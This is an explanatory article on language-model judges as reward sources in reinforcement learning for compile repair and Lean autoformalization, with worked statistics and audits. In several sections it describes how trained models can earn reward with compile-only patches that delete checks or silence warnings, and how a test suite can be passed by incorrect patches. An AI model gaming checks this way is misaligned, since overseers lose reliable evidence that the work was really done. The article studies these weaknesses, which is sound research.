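# Language models as judges of generated code: failed checks, skipped checks and mislabelled rewards

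## How a language model comes to grade generated code

In reinforcement learning, a program produces an output, a procedure assigns the output a number called a reward, and an update to the program's parameters makes outputs with high rewards more likely. With large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, developers first took the reward from a separate model that had learned which answers people prefer. Where they can, they now use an automatic check of whether a mathematics answer matches the answer key or generated code passes its tests. This method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In *Checking the Checkers*, a synthesis of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that most open reasoning models now rely on it.

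Much code comes without tests. A training run can instead use a second language model, the judge, to assess whether the code does what it should, and some software turns the judge's answer into the reward. These rewards are the trained model's only information about what the code should have done, so training depends on how reliable the judge is and on what the software does when the judge returns no answer.

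### From a reward to an update

A common way to turn rewards into updates is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) breaks one round of GRPO into four steps.

1. Sampling. The model in training writes G separate outputs, y_1 to y_G, for the same prompt x.
2. Scoring. A checker gives each output a reward r_i.
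3. Normalising. Each reward becomes an advantage, which measures how far the output lies above or below its own group:

   A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / (std(r_1, …, r_G) + ε)

   Here std is the standard deviation and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.
4. Updating. The parameters θ move by

   Δθ = η · (1/G) · Σ A_i · ∇ log π(y_i | x)

   where η is the step size and π(y_i | x) is the probability that the model gives to output y_i. A positive advantage raises that probability and a negative one lowers it.

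Suppose the model makes eight attempts, of which two receive a reward of 1 and six receive 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure one of −0.58. If six attempts had succeeded instead, the advantages would be +0.58 for a success and −1.73 for a failure. If all eight receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing. Gupta and Joshi note that such groups are common even when the checker makes no mistakes.

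The full method also has a clipping rule, which limits how far one update can move the model, and a penalty that keeps the model close to a reference copy of itself. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in an output is assigned the advantage of the whole output. The older method PPO estimates how much reward to expect using a value model, a second network typically about as large as the one being trained. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead.

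This saves a lot of memory, but it also makes each output's advantage depend on the rewards of the others in its group. In the earlier group with two successes, if the checker wrongly gives a 1 to one of the six failures, all eight advantages change. The mislabelled failure rises from −0.58 to +1.29, the two real successes fall from +1.73 to +1.29, and the other five failures fall to −0.77. The formula also has no term for correctness. As Gupta and Joshi put it, GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including wrong outputs.

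### Code that compiles and is still wrong

For C and C++ the compiler looks like an ideal checker. It is automatic, it gives the same result every time, and a repair that doesn't compile has certainly failed. The trouble is that the converse doesn't hold. Here is an invented example, in which somebody has changed the function `check_limit` so that it needs the amount as well as the account, while one caller still uses the old form:

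```c
int withdraw(struct account *a, long amount)
{
    if (check_limit(a) != 0)   /* error: too few arguments */
        return -1;
    a->balance -= amount;
    return 0;
}
```

The right repair is to write `check_limit(a, amount)`. Deleting the whole `if` statement also makes the file compile, but it lets customers withdraw any amount. A change that makes code compile without fixing what was wrong is a compile-only patch. Under a reward for compiling, this patch would receive the same score as the right repair, and it is easier to write because it doesn't require knowing how `check_limit` must now be called.

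A test that asks for more than the limit and checks whether the function returns −1 would expose the error. But someone has to have written that test, and running it in a large system may require databases, services and hardware that a training environment lacks. Rad and colleagues add that existing test suites cover only some corner cases, and that tests for harder coding problems are sparse and increasingly written by models.

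Language models seem able to write the missing tests in some cases. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used unit tests generated by a small model, ReasonFlux-Coder-4B, as the reward for training the larger Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and the gains were comparable to those from ground-truth labels. This approach looks less promising for repairs to whole repositories. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which the repair tests that language models wrote were defective 61.9% of the time and rejected even the reference patch. The same audit found that established tests also accept incorrect patches. On 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, an automated attacker could find a known-incorrect patch that passed. A judge therefore doesn't have to be perfect to be worth considering, since the alternative is tests that also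 have faults.

### What the judge sees and returns

NVIDIA's documentation for NeMo Gym, its toolkit for building training environments, shows how a program calls a judge in practice. When the model being trained has finished, a function named `verify()` pastes its output into a prompt template, sends the prompt to the judge, searches the reply for one of two agreed labels and returns a number. NVIDIA's worked example is about needless refusals. Its labels stand for "complied" and "refused" and are worth 1 and 0, and the verdict is whichever label appears first in the reply.

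NVIDIA recommends grading with deterministic code wherever exact answers or executable tests exist, because it is faster, cheaper and more stable. A language model judge is for criteria that are hard to program, such as whether two texts mean the same thing. The judge adds delay and cost, its results vary somewhat from one call to the next, and it may favor text in a particular position in the prompt.

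A judge can work with or without a correct answer in front of it. Shen, Tu and Wang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge*, did without, on mathematics problems. Their judge reads the student model's reasoning and has to answer "Yes" or "No", and the reward comes from the probabilities of those two words:

u = (log p(Yes) − log p(No)) / τ

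reward = 1 / (1 + e^(−u)), or 0 if this falls below a threshold

With the scaling constant τ set to 1, a judge that assigns 80% probability to "Yes" and 20% to "No" gives a reward of 0.8. Before any training, Shen and colleagues compared several such signals on a scale where the answer key scores 100. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the model Qwen3-8B scored 88.0 as a yes/no judge without a reference and 86.5 when it graded on a numerical scale with a reference response.

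References may still be useful for judging code. The two set-ups also differ in the form of the answer, and a mathematical derivation contains most of what a reader needs to check it, while code often doesn't. The withdrawal function looks fine without the `if` statement unless the reader knows that the limit was supposed to stay. Gupta and Joshi also report a case in which a checker without references rejected 68% of wrong outputs from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. A reference repair, which is a known correct change to the same code, gives the judge something definite to compare with. However, most errors have several good repairs, so the judge may wrongly reject one that differs from the reference.

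### False positives, false negatives and Youden's J

A judge can go wrong in two directions. A false positive is an incorrect output that it accepts, and a false negative is a correct output that it rejects. Take 100 invented patches, all of which compile:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct patches | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Incorrect patches | 12 | 48 | 60 |

The false-negative rate is 4 out of 40, or 10%. The false-positive rate is 12 out of 60, or 20%. (This differs from the share of accepted patches that are wrong, which is 12 out of 48, or 25%.) Youden's J, which the statistician W. J. Youden proposed in 1950 for diagnostic tests, combines the two rates. It is the share of correct outputs accepted minus the share of incorrect outputs accepted:

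J = 36/40 − 12/60 = 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7

The judge's accuracy, the share of patches it grades correctly, is 84% here, but accuracy depends heavily on the mix of correct and incorrect patches. A judge that accepts every patch in a set of 90 correct and 10 incorrect ones is right 90% of the time and has a J of zero.

For training, J is the more useful number. If the reward is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, the correct patches in the table receive 0.9 on average and the incorrect ones 0.2. GRPO subtracts the group's mean from every reward, so the judge's overall leniency cancels out and the gap between the two averages, which is J, remains. Rad and colleagues show that the expected advantage of a correct output exceeds that of an incorrect one by J divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. A judge with J = 1 is perfect. At J = 0 its rewards carry no information about correctness,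 and below zero they favour incorrect outputs. This assumes that the chance of an error depends only on whether the output is correct. A judge that consistently misjudges one kind of output can have a respectable J and still train the model poorly.

### The compile-repair study

A May 2026 study of compile repair trains a model with this kind of judge and describes the pipeline in enough detail to follow a patch from the compiler to the training update. The researchers started with 12,618 failed C and C++ builds from an internal build system and kept 1,510, using 1,110 for training and 400 for evaluation. The median reference repair changes three lines in one file, while the median repository has 1,339 source files.

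To make the reference repairs, the researchers took the patch a developer had submitted, used a language model to remove changes unrelated to the error, and rebuilt the code. If the trimmed patch failed to apply or compile twice, they used the developer's original. The label "known correct" therefore relies on a developer's judgement and a successful build, without any tests.

The model in training is Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct, an open-weight coding model from Alibaba. It works as an agent inside a sealed container, where it can read and edit files, run shell commands and call the compiler for up to 50 steps. It makes eight attempts at each build failure, and these form the group for GRPO. When an attempt has run its normal course, the pipeline builds the code one last time. Only if that build succeeds does the pipeline call the judge, Kimi-K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The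 judge receives the compiler's error, the generated patch and the reference repair. Its instructions are to compare what the two changes do rather than how they look, and to return "consistent" or "inconsistent". This is a semantic check, and it completes what the researchers call a layered reward:

| Outcome of the attempt | Reward |
|---|---|
| The code does not compile | 0 |
| The code compiles, and the judge finds it inconsistent with the reference | 0.5 |
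| The code compiles, and the judge finds it consistent with the reference | 1 |

A compiled patch that never receives a usable verdict also gets 0.5.

The middle tier distinguishes partial progress from complete failure. Shen and colleagues describe a similar scale for programs that solve mathematics problems, with 0 for code that fails to compile or times out, 0.1 for code that runs but gives a wrong answer, and 1 for a right answer. The middle tier here is much higher, at 0.5, and under GRPO its effect depends on the other scores in the group. Suppose three of the eight attempts fail to compile, three only compile and two are consistent. Their advantages are −1.12, +0.16 and +1.44, so the update makes the compile-only patches slightly more likely. If all eight compile and four are consistent, the compile-only patches have an advantage of −1, and the update makes them less likely. Training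 therefore reinforces compile-only patches while compiling is hard, but stops doing so once most attempts compile.

Accuracy on the 400 evaluation samples rose from 38.5% to 53.5% over the full training. The same judge graded these samples, and the researchers separately checked some of its verdicts against human reviewers. The build records are private, so outsiders cannot rerun the experiment.

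If the patch that deletes the withdrawal limit receives a reward of 0.5 from this pipeline, the judge may have compared it with the reference and correctly found it inconsistent. The judge's server may also have timed out, in which case a flawless repair would have received 0.5 too. The two cases can't be distinguished from the reward alone. Human reviewers or tests can establish whether a verdict is right, but finding out whether the judge gave one means checking the logs. Even a very accurate judge doesn't help with a patch it never assessed. The label's effect on training depends on the seven other rewards in the group and on whether the same mistake keeps recurring in a form the model can learn to produce.

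## What semantic consistency means for code, and how well models judge it

A verdict of "consistent" is ambiguous unless we know what the judge compared the code with. Researchers use "semantic consistency" for three different relations, and a patch can satisfy one and fail another.

### Three relations with one name

The strictest form of semantic consistency is equivalence between two programs. *EquiBench* (2025), a set of 2,400 program pairs for testing language models, uses a definition from programming-language research, under which two programs are equivalent if they produce identical outputs for all possible inputs. Agreement on a million inputs therefore doesn't prove equivalence, since one differing output on another input is enough to rule it out.

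The relation between a program and a description in ordinary language is looser. Suppose the description specifies a list of customers sorted by surname. One program puts two customers named Smith in the order they joined, and another sorts them by first name. Both programs satisfy the description, but they aren't equivalent. Descriptions also omit what everybody takes for granted, such as that sorting a list shouldn't delete anyone from it, so the judge has to infer some of what the writer wanted.

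The third relation is between two statements. Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write theorems and proofs so that a computer can check them, and autoformalization is the automatic translation of ordinary mathematical text into such a language. A translation is faithful if the formal statement means the same thing as the original. Lean can check that a statement is well formed and that a proof of it is valid, but not that the statement matches what the mathematician meant. A Lean statement can therefore compile and still have the wrong meaning, much like the compile-only patch. Much of the detailed evidence on semantic judges comes from research on autoformalization.

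The choice of relation changes the labels. *SemantEq* (2026) started with 1,303 pairs of a reference formalization and a candidate, which people had labelled by whether the candidate was faithful to the informal text. A review of the positive labels for equivalence with the reference changed 102 to non-equivalent. Some of these changes may correct ordinary labelling mistakes, and 88 came from pairs that SemantEq's own checker had not accepted, so the review wasn't an independent sample.

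The judge in the compile-repair study receives both a reference repair, which suggests judging by equivalence, and the compiler's error, which is a very short description of what needs fixing. The instruction to compare what the two changes do doesn't specify which differences matter.

### Why no program can decide equivalence

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program eventually stops. It follows that no procedure can decide equivalence either. Suppose somebody had one. Take any program P and any input x, and write two small programs:

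1. The first ignores its own input, runs P on x, and then prints 0.
2. The second prints 0 immediately.

These two are equivalent exactly when P stops on x. The supposed procedure would therefore tell us whether P stops, which Turing ruled out. (Real computers have finite memory, which makes the question answerable in principle, but the number of states to check is far too large for this to help.)

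Many individual pairs are still decidable. A test on which two programs differ disproves equivalence, and a proof can establish it, though a tool that relies on proofs will sometimes reach no result. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela et al., 2026) applies such a tool to pairs of Lean statements. The tool tries to prove each statement from the other, and each proof must use the statement it starts from. Otherwise any two true theorems would pass, since one could prove the second and ignore the first. Of 183 pairs that two judges had accepted as translations of the same theorem, the tool certified 113 as equivalent and reached no result on the other 70. It certified all 46 pairs that used the same encoding but only 67 of the 137 that used different ones.

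A language model judge can also return a verdict on those 70 pairs. It reads both texts and predicts whether they mean the same thing. It may trace an example or list the differences, but it doesn't produce a certificate that someone else could check. Unlike a prover, it can use background knowledge about what programmers and mathematicians usually intend. How often its predictions are right has to be measured, and for some patches the right answer depends on how semantic consistency is defined.

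### Four hard cases

In the withdrawal example, the reference repair adds the missing argument to `check_limit`. Another programmer might instead delete the check from `withdraw` and put a correct one into every function that calls it. A direct call to `withdraw` would then ignore the limit, unlike in the reference, but the program as a whole would behave the same because every withdrawal still goes through a check. The repair is therefore equivalent to the reference if we compare whole programs, but not if we compare individual functions. A judge that sees only the change to `withdraw` could not tell this repair from the compile-only patch that removes the limit.

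Patches that silence a compiler warning can be hard to classify. Many projects tell the compiler to treat warnings as errors, so a warning can stop the build. Suppose the compiler warns that the code ignores the result of writing to disk. The reference checks the result and retries if the write fails, while the generated patch switches the warning off. Both versions compile and behave identically until the disk is full, when only the reference retries the write, so they aren't equivalent. The patch still satisfies the description "make the build succeed". If the developer had also switched the warning off, because the file was unimportant, the same patch would match the reference.

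A repair might pass the right argument but also write a line to a log file. The extra line doesn't change the account balance or return value, but the repair fails the strict definition if the log counts as output. Most reviewers would probably accept it, unless the line revealed an account number or slowed the program badly. Whoever writes the judge's instructions has to specify when extra logging is acceptable, or the judge will decide case by case.

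The last case is a formal statement with one weakened hypothesis. Weakening a hypothesis makes a theorem cover more cases, so it may become false. "Every nonzero number has a reciprocal" is true, but it is false without the word "nonzero". The change can be very hard to notice. In one textbook statement in *Beyond Compilation*, a nonempty set of real matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The Lean version reads like a literal translation, but it is false because Lean's mathematics library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition but doesn't contain the identity. On a scale of 0 to 10 for faithfulness, GPT-5.2 gave this translation a 6 and Gemini-2.5-Pro gave it a 10. The three human reviewers gave it 10, 5 and 2.

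A weakened conclusion makes the theorem easier to prove. *Beyond Gold Standards* (Zhang, Valentino and colleagues, 2025) shows a competition problem about proving that an expression has the minimum value 12. The human-written formal version states only that the expression is never less than 12, and omits that it ever equals 12. Other translations replace part of the original statement with something different. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) describes one that turned "a design by Max" into a design that Max adores, a change the paper's judge missed.

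### Judging programs against their descriptions

*CODE-DITING* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models judge code when they see only the problem description and the program. Four small coding models wrote the programs, and the researchers removed all comments. They ran existing tests to label each program correct or incorrect. When a program passed the original tests but failed an expanded set, three of the researchers reviewed it by hand.

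The table gives the accuracy of three judges, each with the prompt that worked best for it on average.

| Test set | Programs | Share correct | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval-Judge | 640 | 75.0% | 77.3% | 87.3% | 92.5% |
| MBPP-Judge | 1,512 | 65.9% | 72.6% | 80.7% | 82.8% |
| BigCodeBench-Judge | 800 | 40.1% | 52.5% | 70.6% | 74.8% |

HumanEval and MBPP consist mostly of short, self-contained exercises. BigCodeBench tasks combine functions from 139 software libraries and are closer to ordinary programming work. On BigCodeBench-Judge, GPT-3.5-turbo was less accurate than a judge that always answered "incorrect", which would be right 59.9% of the time.

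The two error rates can also be reconstructed from the published accuracy, F1 and correlation scores. On HumanEval-Judge, DeepSeek-R1 accepted about 8% of incorrect programs and rejected about 7% of correct ones, which gives a Youden's J of 0.85. On BigCodeBench-Judge, it accepted about 20% of incorrect programs and rejected about 34% of correct ones, which gives a J of 0.47. Some of this drop may come from the labels. HumanEval-plus, the source of HumanEval-Judge, averages 764 tests per problem, while BigCodeBench averages 5.6 per task, although these cover 99% of the code's branches on average.

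Accuracy also depends on the prompt. GPT-4o's accuracy on HumanEval-Judge was 73.1% with a plain question and 88.0% with either of two more structured prompts, one of which makes the model summarise the code first. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, did best with the plain question. An accuracy figure therefore applies only to a specific model and prompt, and a training run that changes the prompt needs a new measurement.

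These judges are all several generations old, and so are the models that wrote the programs, which had between 1.3 and 7 billion parameters. Current judges are very likely better at the same test, but it's less clear how well they would judge code from current models, whose remaining mistakes are presumably subtler. The programs are also complete functions, so the experiment doesn't measure how well models judge a patch to a repository with more than a thousand files.

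### References that are themselves wrong

*ReForm* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced ConsistencyCheck, a benchmark for testing judges of formal statements. Its 859 items come from two widely used collections, miniF2F (problems from school mathematics competitions) and ProofNet (undergraduate theorems). Two annotators compared each formal statement with the original problem, and a third, more senior annotator reviewed their work and set the final label.

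Gemini-2.5-Pro agreed with the label on 85.8% of the items, Qwen3-235B on 82.9%, GPT-5 on 82.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 77.2%. All four models date from 2025 and have successors. Gemini was the most accurate but less cautious than GPT-5. It rejected only 3.1% of the faithful statements, while GPT-5 rejected 17.1%. But 15.6% of the statements Gemini accepted were wrong, compared with 11.1% for GPT-5.

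The annotators also found semantic errors in 16.4% of the human-written statements in miniF2F and 38.5% of those in ProofNet. In one ProofNet exercise, a polynomial has the constant term √11 and the task is to prove that a certain number has degree at most 80. The formal version uses 11 instead of √11 and "less than 80" instead of "at most 80". The miniF2F figure depends partly on a convention, because the annotators also counted a statement as wrong if it included an answer that the original problem didn't give.

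Other audits confirm that such errors are common. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found 16 problems that are unprovable as stated, for reasons such as missing brackets. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) mentions a statement that requires m ≠ 0 where it should require n ≠ 0. Careful review reduces these errors but doesn't eliminate them. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), people translated 50 theorems by hand and reviewed the translations. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol then found errors in 11 of them. In another seven cases, the models found that the published paper itself had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one.

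A wrong reference produces wrong rewards even if the judge makes no mistakes. Suppose a developer's repair had removed the withdrawal limit. A judge comparing patches with that repair would correctly find the compile-only patch consistent and a proper repair inconsistent, so the first would receive a reward of 1 and the second 0.5. Some of the reference repairs in the compile-repair study are probably wrong too, because they only had to come from a developer and compile. But developers write patches for a working system and often test them in use, so the error rates for mathematics don't carry over to their patches.

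### Two judges that must agree

One way to reduce false positives is to accept only what two judges both accept. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Autoformalizer with Tool Feedback*, tested this on nearly identical formal statements. They sampled 800 mathematics problems, each with a valid formal statement, and had Gemini-2.5-Pro slightly alter the statements. They kept only altered versions that still compiled, shared more than 95% of their characters with the original and, according to a human check, differed from it in meaning. The last column is computed from the two error rates.

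| Rule for accepting a statement | Altered statements accepted | Valid statements rejected | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B accepts | 8.3% | 32.4% | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-32B accepts | 9.5% | 26.3% | 0.64 |
| Both accept | 5.8% | 40.3% | 0.54 |

Requiring both judges to agree removes roughly a third of the false positives, but raises the share of valid statements rejected to 40%. J is lower than for either judge alone. Losing many correct examples may still be worthwhile if training on a few false positives would give the model a bad habit.

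The gain is small because the two judges make many of the same mistakes. If their errors were independent, both would accept only 0.8% of the altered statements (0.083 × 0.095), but the actual rate is about seven times as high. Qwen3-32B accepted about 70% of the altered statements that QwQ-32B wrongly accepted. Both models come from Alibaba's Qwen team, so some overlap isn't surprising.

Judges from different companies can also overlap heavily in what they accept. The criterion in *Beyond Compilation* requires a grade of at least 9 out of 10 from both GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro. Gemini accepted 1,309 of the 1,326 outputs that GPT-5.2 had accepted, so adding it changed very little. The criterion still agreed with the majority of three human reviewers on 54 of 59 randomly sampled outputs, and the reviewers confirmed 44 of the 46 it had accepted. Of the seven outputs that compiled but that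 the judges rejected, the reviewers considered three faithful, so the criterion was sometimes too strict.

A judge's approval is also weaker evidence when the system revises its output to get that approval. Guo and colleagues' finished system rewrites its statements until both judges pass them or it runs out of attempts. On a set of 100 combinatorics problems, the judges passed 65% of its statements on average, while human experts passed 49%.

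### Old judges, new models

*Beyond Compilation* used GPT-5.2, which is no longer a current model, to grade translations by two newer models. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each translated 227 textbook statements into Lean, and GPT-5.2 rejected 54 of the translations that compiled. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed these rejections and classified only 4 as real translation errors. They attributed 32 to mistakes by GPT-5.2, 11 to defects in the original statements, and 7 to one or both of these causes.

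The result calls for caution because Opus was reviewing some of its own work, and the same review had missed about one error in six in an earlier comparison with human labels. But part of the result doesn't depend on any reviewer. In nine cases, GPT-5.2 gave different grades to two translations that Lean proved equivalent.

GPT-5.2 didn't have to become worse for this to happen. For six of seven weaker systems, the same kind of review found that between 78% and 100% of the rejections were justified. Let e be the share of a model's outputs that are wrong, m the share of wrong outputs that the judge accepts, and f the share of correct outputs that it rejects. The share of rejections that are justified is

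e(1 − m) / [e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f]

When m and f are both 10%, the judge's J is 0.8, but the share of its rejections that are justified depends on how many outputs are wrong. That share is 79% if 30% of the outputs are wrong and 8% if only 1% are. As a model improves during training, fewer of its outputs are wrong, so a growing share of its low rewards will be undeserved. This effect should be modest for the compile-repair model because it still fails often enough.

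Current models do better as judges. In *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 460 mathematical items and gave them the definitions and conventions that each statement depends on. The models matched phrases in the text with parts of the Lean code and labelled each match, and the labels determined the verdict. GPT-6 Astra's verdicts had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on faithful and on unfaithful items) of 93.1%, which corresponds to a J of 0.86.

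Astra was much weaker at identifying what was wrong. It found every defect in only 34.3% of the defective items, and in 4.5% of those with two or more defects. This is tolerable for a binary reward, because one correctly identified defect is enough to reject an item. It would be a bigger problem if training also fed the judge's explanations back to the model.

The more worrying result for code is that Astra usually failed to identify items that lacked the information needed for a verdict. Feng and colleagues removed the surrounding text from 146 items, which left 85 undecidable because reasonable readings of the same words led to opposite verdicts. Astra identified only 28.2% of these as undecidable. For 52 of the 85, it judged both readings correctly when they were spelled out, but gave a definite verdict on every attempt when they weren't. A code judge that sees only part of the change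 faces the same problem with the repair that moves the limit check into other files. If the only permitted answers are "consistent" and "inconsistent", the judge can't report that information is missing, even if it detects this.

### Is recognising correct code easier than writing it?

The case for judged rewards depends partly on the idea that checking is easier than producing. If it is, a judge can usefully grade a model as capable as itself. Chen and colleagues hold this view about formal statements, and their results seem to support it. GPT-5 wrote a faithful statement for 42.4% of the problems, averaged over four benchmarks, but judged statements correctly 82.5% of the time. For Gemini-2.5-Pro, the figures are 10.1% and 85.8%.

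However, this comparison favours judging, because random guessing gets half of the yes-or-no questions right but produces no valid Lean. Most of the failures in writing were also failures to compile. Only 20.2% of Gemini's statements and 48.8% of GPT-5's compiled. Another model judged about 87% of GPT-5's compiled statements to be faithful, which is slightly higher than GPT-5's own accuracy as a judge. This shows that much of the apparent gap comes from knowing Lean's syntax, which matters more for writing than for judging. It doesn't show that judging is harder, because the problems on which GPT-5 wrote valid Lean were probably easier than average.

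The audit of the Annals theorems is better evidence for the optimistic view, because the models found mistakes that the people who wrote and reviewed the statements had missed. But the models ran at their highest effort settings and checked each file three times, which is far more computation than a training run can use on each of thousands of patches.

There are also reasons to expect judging code to be hard. A judge has to follow the author's approach instead of choosing one it understands. It can reject a program after finding one input on which it fails, but to accept the program it has to rule out failures on every input. An agent that writes code can also compile, run and correct it, while a judge that only reads the code gets no such feedback.

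People find the task difficult too. In *Beyond Gold Standards*, two human evaluators ranked three formal versions of each of 50 statements from miniF2F and 50 from ProofNet. They agreed on 70% of the pairwise comparisons for miniF2F and 69% for ProofNet, but on the full ranking for only 38% and 22% of the statements. GPT-5.4, which graded nine narrow properties separately, matched one evaluator on 75% of the ProofNet pairs and the other on 71%. On this evidence, a good model judge agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other, and their disagreement limits how precisely anyone can measure the judge's quality.

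The compile-repair judge reads a reference repair that the model in training never sees, an advantage these comparisons leave out. For ordinary repairs, this probably makes recognizing a correct repair easier than writing one. None of the experiments on judges described here used Kimi-K2.5 or asked a judge to compare two patches for a large repository, so the researchers' check against human reviewers is the most direct evidence of the judge's accuracy.

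## Measuring a judge's errors against human reviewers

In the compile-repair study, *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) checked how often their judge was right by having people grade 400 patches it had already graded. Their audit is more careful than most, and it also shows how easily a correction for judge errors can go wrong.

### The audit of 400 patches

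The patches came from four checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. All four began as the same base model but trained on different signals:

- a reward for compiling alone;
- a binary reward, under which a compile-only patch gets 0 instead of 0.5;
- the layered reward (the "layered model" below);
- the layered reward plus a score for each step of an attempt, which strengthens the update on useful steps and weakens it on wasted ones (the "step-scored model").

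The researchers drew 100 compiled patches from each checkpoint's attempts at the 400 evaluation samples, 50 that the judge had marked consistent with the reference repair and 50 that it had marked inconsistent. Two annotators who knew the build system labelled every patch independently, without seeing the judge's verdict or knowing which checkpoint had produced the patch. A third person settled their disagreements.

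Hiding the judge's verdict from reviewers matters because people tend to agree with an answer they have already seen. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) tests a judge that checks recommended titles against a catalogue, and its labelling form displayed the judge's verdict. The researchers acknowledge that this biases the labels towards the verdict, which makes a judge look more accurate than it is.

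| | People: consistent | People: inconsistent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: consistent | 176 | 24 | 200 |
| Judge: inconsistent | 16 | 184 | 200 |

The judge agreed with the final human label on 360 of the 400 patches, or 90%. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance. It divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. Chance agreement here is 50%, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80.

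The two annotators agreed with each other on 372 patches (93%, with a kappa of 0.86), and by that measure the judge seems almost as good as a person. The final label matched exactly one annotator in each of the 28 disputed cases, so the annotators matched it 96.5% of the time on average. Comparing the judge with this second figure favours the annotators, since their own labels determined the final one. The gap between the judge and a person is probably larger than the first comparison suggests and smaller than the second suggests.

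### Where the judge and the reviewers disagreed

In 24 cases the judge accepted a patch that the reviewers rejected. Eleven of these patches suppressed a compiler diagnostic without fixing its cause, and six used a blunt workaround such as disabling a warning. The other seven made unrelated changes, such as adding a log line or a different fallback. Under its prompt, the judge must check whether the repaired program gives the same output for the same input and keeps its logical flow, so most of these patches seem to fail the judge's criteria as well as the reviewers' standards.

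In the 16 opposite cases, the judge rejected a good repair. Ten of these repairs did the same thing as the reference in a different place or form, like the repair that moves the withdrawal limit into the calling functions. The other six used a different but correct approach, and the judge gave too much weight to differences in the text. The prompt may be partly responsible, because its instruction to preserve the "computation process" gives the judge a reason to reject a program that produces the right output by a different computation.

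The two kinds of error partly cancel if we only want to know how many patches are correct. In the audit sample, the judge accepted 200 patches and the reviewers 192, a difference of 2 percentage points. The catalogue judge in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* made 24 errors, 8 in one direction and 16 in the other, which shifted the overall rate by only 4 points. The errors don't cancel in training, because each patch receives its own reward. If the reviewers were right, all 40 disputed patches would have received the wrong reward.

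The reviewers compared each patch with the reference repair, so the audit can't reveal where the reference itself is wrong.

### What sampling by verdict can estimate

The researchers chose 200 patches that the judge had called consistent and 200 that it had called inconsistent, which makes it easy to estimate how often each verdict is right. The judge was right about 176 of the patches it called consistent (88%) and 184 of those it called inconsistent (92%).

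Sensitivity is the share of correct patches that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of incorrect patches that it rejects. Youden's J is their sum minus 1. Li and colleagues calculate sensitivity and specificity directly from the columns of the table, as 176/192 = 91.7% and 184/208 = 88.5%. These figures would be right if the judge accepted exactly half of all compiled patches. Otherwise, the sample overrepresents one of the two verdicts.

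An invented case shows how much this can matter. Suppose the judge accepts 900 of 1,000 compiled patches and rejects 100, and its verdicts are right as often as in the audit:

| | Correct patches | Incorrect patches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 792 | 108 | 900 |
| Judge rejects | 8 | 92 | 100 |

Sensitivity is now 792/800 = 99%, but specificity is only 92/200 = 46%, so J is 0.45. An audit of 50 accepted and 50 rejected patches would still give an estimated J of about 0.80, because it weights the rare rejections as heavily as the common acceptances.

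To estimate sensitivity and specificity correctly, we have to weight each row by how often the judge gives that verdict. On the evaluation samples, 86.25% of the layered model's attempts compiled and the judge accepted 48% of all attempts, which is 56% of those that compiled. For the step-scored model, 89.75% compiled and the judge accepted 53% of all attempts, which is 59% of those that compiled. With these weights, sensitivity is about 93% for the layered model and 94% for the step-scored model, and specificity is about 86% and 84%. Youden's J falls slightly, from 0.80 to between 0.78 and 0.79. The judge is still good, but it accepts roughly one in seven incorrect patches that compile, compared with the unweighted estimate of one in nine.

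### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Once we know a judge's error rates, we can use them to correct the scores it produces. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard formula in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Let θ be the true share of correct outputs and p the share that the judge accepts. Some accepted outputs are correct and the rest are false positives:

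p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (J. Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows why an uncorrected score can be too high or too low. In its example, a judge accepts 30% of incorrect answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. This judge overrates any model whose true accuracy is below 75% and underrates any model above that. A weak model produces many wrong answers for the judge to accept by mistake, while a strong model produces many correct answers for it to reject.

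Li and colleagues use the correction to compare the layered model with the step-scored model. The uncorrected gap is 5 points, from 48% to 53%. With a sensitivity of 0.917 and a specificity of 0.885, they get

(0.48 − 0.115) / 0.802 = 0.455

(0.53 − 0.115) / 0.802 = 0.517

Both scores fall, but the gap between them grows to 6.2 points because the formula subtracts the same amount from each score and then divides by J, which is less than 1. The researchers conclude that the improvement remains after the correction and is, if anything, larger than the one measured from the judge's verdicts.

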